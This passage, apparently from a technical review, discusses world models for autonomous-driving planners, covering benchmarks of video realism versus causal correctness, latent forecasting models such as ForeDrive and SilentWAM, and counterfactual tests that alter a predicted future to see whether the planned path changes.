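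General-purpose video generators have a similar problem with physical changes. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine image-to-video models on pairs of scenes that differed in one physical condition. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical even though the change should have altered what happened. In others, the change had the wrong effect. The models also altered motion that the change shouldn't have affected. The best overlap with the correct regions was about 0.25 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The paper didn't test driving models, but some driving models start from general video generators, so they may inherit the weakness.

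Picture quality won't reveal such faults. Liang and colleagues describe WorldLens, a benchmark that scores driving world models separately on several criteria, including how realistic their videos are, how well the models follow actions and how useful they are for other tasks. A related study tested six models on 24 measures within the same framework. Liang and colleagues conclude from this work that realistic video doesn't guarantee correct geometry or behavior.

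An engineer can check whether a video followed a command by working out from its frames how the car moved. Zhang, Li and Li (2026) note in *IDOL* that ReSim, a driving simulator from 2025, does this with an inverse dynamics model. If the command was to move 1 m to the left and the car in the video moves only 0.2 m, the video largely failed to follow the command, even if it looks sharp. The check covers only the car's own movement, so a video could pass and still show the pedestrian behaving unrealistically.

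Training can make forecasts more sensitive to the car's path, but not necessarily more accurate. *TrajWAM* (Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues, 2026) randomly altered recorded paths and penalised the model if its forecasts for the altered and real paths were too similar. No recording shows what would have followed the altered path, so the model learns that the future should differ without learning how. On 120 simulated routes, this penalty raised the average driving score by 2.05 points, even though forecast error rose slightly, from 0.02985 to 0.03020. Forecasts can therefore become more useful for training a planner while becoming slightly less accurate.

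### Forecasts that nobody can watch

Many planners now predict latents without ever producing a picture. One reason is speed, since GAIA-1 needs 576 image tokens for each frame while SparseWAM needs 16. The other is that most of a picture doesn't matter for driving, yet a video model has to get even the brickwork behind a pedestrian right. *WA-JEPA* (2026) argues that the latents inside video generators mainly serve to reproduce images, which may limit how well they represent the parts of the future that affect what the car should do.

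ForeDrive, a typical example, uses one front-camera image and the car's current motion to predict latents for the scene one, two, three and four seconds ahead. In training, it learns to match the latents that an image encoder computes from the real future frames. The planner combines the predicted latents with those of the current image, and learned gates control how much each time step contributes.

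*SilentWAM* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network to fill in hidden future frames. The planner then reads the network's internal states at the positions where those frames would go, before the network has produced any frames. This lets the planned path depend on something like a forecast while adding very little time. The model takes 60 milliseconds and scores 92.0 on NAVSIM, slightly above SimWAM's 91.9 after reinforcement learning.

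The drawback is that an engineer can't see what the forecast contains. They again have to decide in advance what to look for, and then train a probe to find it.

The engineer could train a decoder to turn the latents into pictures, but it might add details the latents don't contain. If the latents record only that something upright is at the kerb, a decoder trained on street scenes may draw a complete pedestrian with a face and a coat. With SilentWAM, the engineer could let the network finish filling in the frames, but training it to plan may have changed what its internal states represent.

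It might be safer to show the engineer the ten real frames from stored drives whose latents are closest to the predicted ones. If all ten contain a pedestrian in the road, the forecast probably includes one. If they contain a mixture of pedestrians, litter bins and signposts, the latents probably don't distinguish between them, which a decoder would hide by drawing only one.

### Changing the forecast and nothing else

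Comparing planners trained with and without a forecast can't show whether a particular planner uses its forecast. The direct test is to change the forecast in a trained planner while holding the camera images, motion priors and random numbers fixed, then measure how far the planned path moves. This is the same experiment as editing a VLA's stated reasoning before it plans.

A model that generates different futures from the same scene can supply the changes itself. In the van scene, an engineer could take one future in which the pedestrian waits ($f$), another in which they wait ($f'$) and one in which they step out ($f^{*}$), and have the planner use each in turn. With $\pi(o, f)$ for the path planned from observation $o$ and future $f$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distance between two paths, the effect of the crossing is

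$$\Delta = \mathcal{D}\big(\pi(o, f^{*}),\, \pi(o, f)\big) - \mathcal{D}\big(\pi(o, f'),\, \pi(o, f)\big)$$

The second term allows for small differences between any two videos, such as the position of a shadow. If the crossing moves the end of the path by 4.5 m and swapping one waiting pedestrian for another moves it by 0.5 m, the effect is 4 m. The engineer should average over many futures of each kind and check that the path became shorter.

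ForeDrive gives only one forecast for each scene, so the engineer would have to create an altered one another way. They could take the recorded frame from two seconds later, add or remove a pedestrian with an image editor, and encode the original and edited frames with the encoder that supplied the training targets. The predictor learned to produce latents like these, so the planner should be able to use them.

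A cruder test would give the planner the forecast from another street. If the path stayed the same, the planner would probably be ignoring its forecast. If the path changed, the engineer would learn less, because the two streets would differ in many ways, including the shape of the road, and the change might have nothing to do with pedestrians. ForeDrive also gives the planner a prediction of the car's own speed and acceleration, which an engineer would have to test separately from the predicted scene.

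Wang and colleagues attribute ForeDrive's gains partly to letting the planner use predicted futures, but they measure those gains with benchmark scores, which may not show how much a path changes. If the car stopped 2 m earlier for the pedestrian, its path would change a good deal but its score would hardly change.

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in the action itself, using two robot controllers that can read their own predicted video. Mixing noise into the predicted frames, up to equal parts noise and frame, changed the actions by less than 1%. Swapping the order of the two predicted frames changed them by about 2% on familiar tasks and by 13% to 14% under unfamiliar conditions, where the robots' success rate also fell by 24% to 32%.

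The controllers therefore depended more on the direction of motion than on the frames' exact content. If driving planners work the same way, an engineer who studies a predicted video may be examining details that the planner barely uses. But the two changes weren't equally severe, since even the strongest noise left half of the original content. Robots moving objects around a table also have less need than cars to predict what people will do.

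*Utility-WAM* (2026) measures the same quantity, how a predicted future changes the action, while holding the model's parameters and data fixed. It corrects changes that make the action worse, then uses the results to decide when generating a future is worthwhile.

Neither of these studies changes just one event in a car's predicted future and measures how the planned path changes. In the van scene, an engineer could do this by giving the planner two forecasts, one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which they stay put. If the path is 5, 9, 12 and 14 m both times, the engineer can rule out the predicted crossing as the reason the car slowed.
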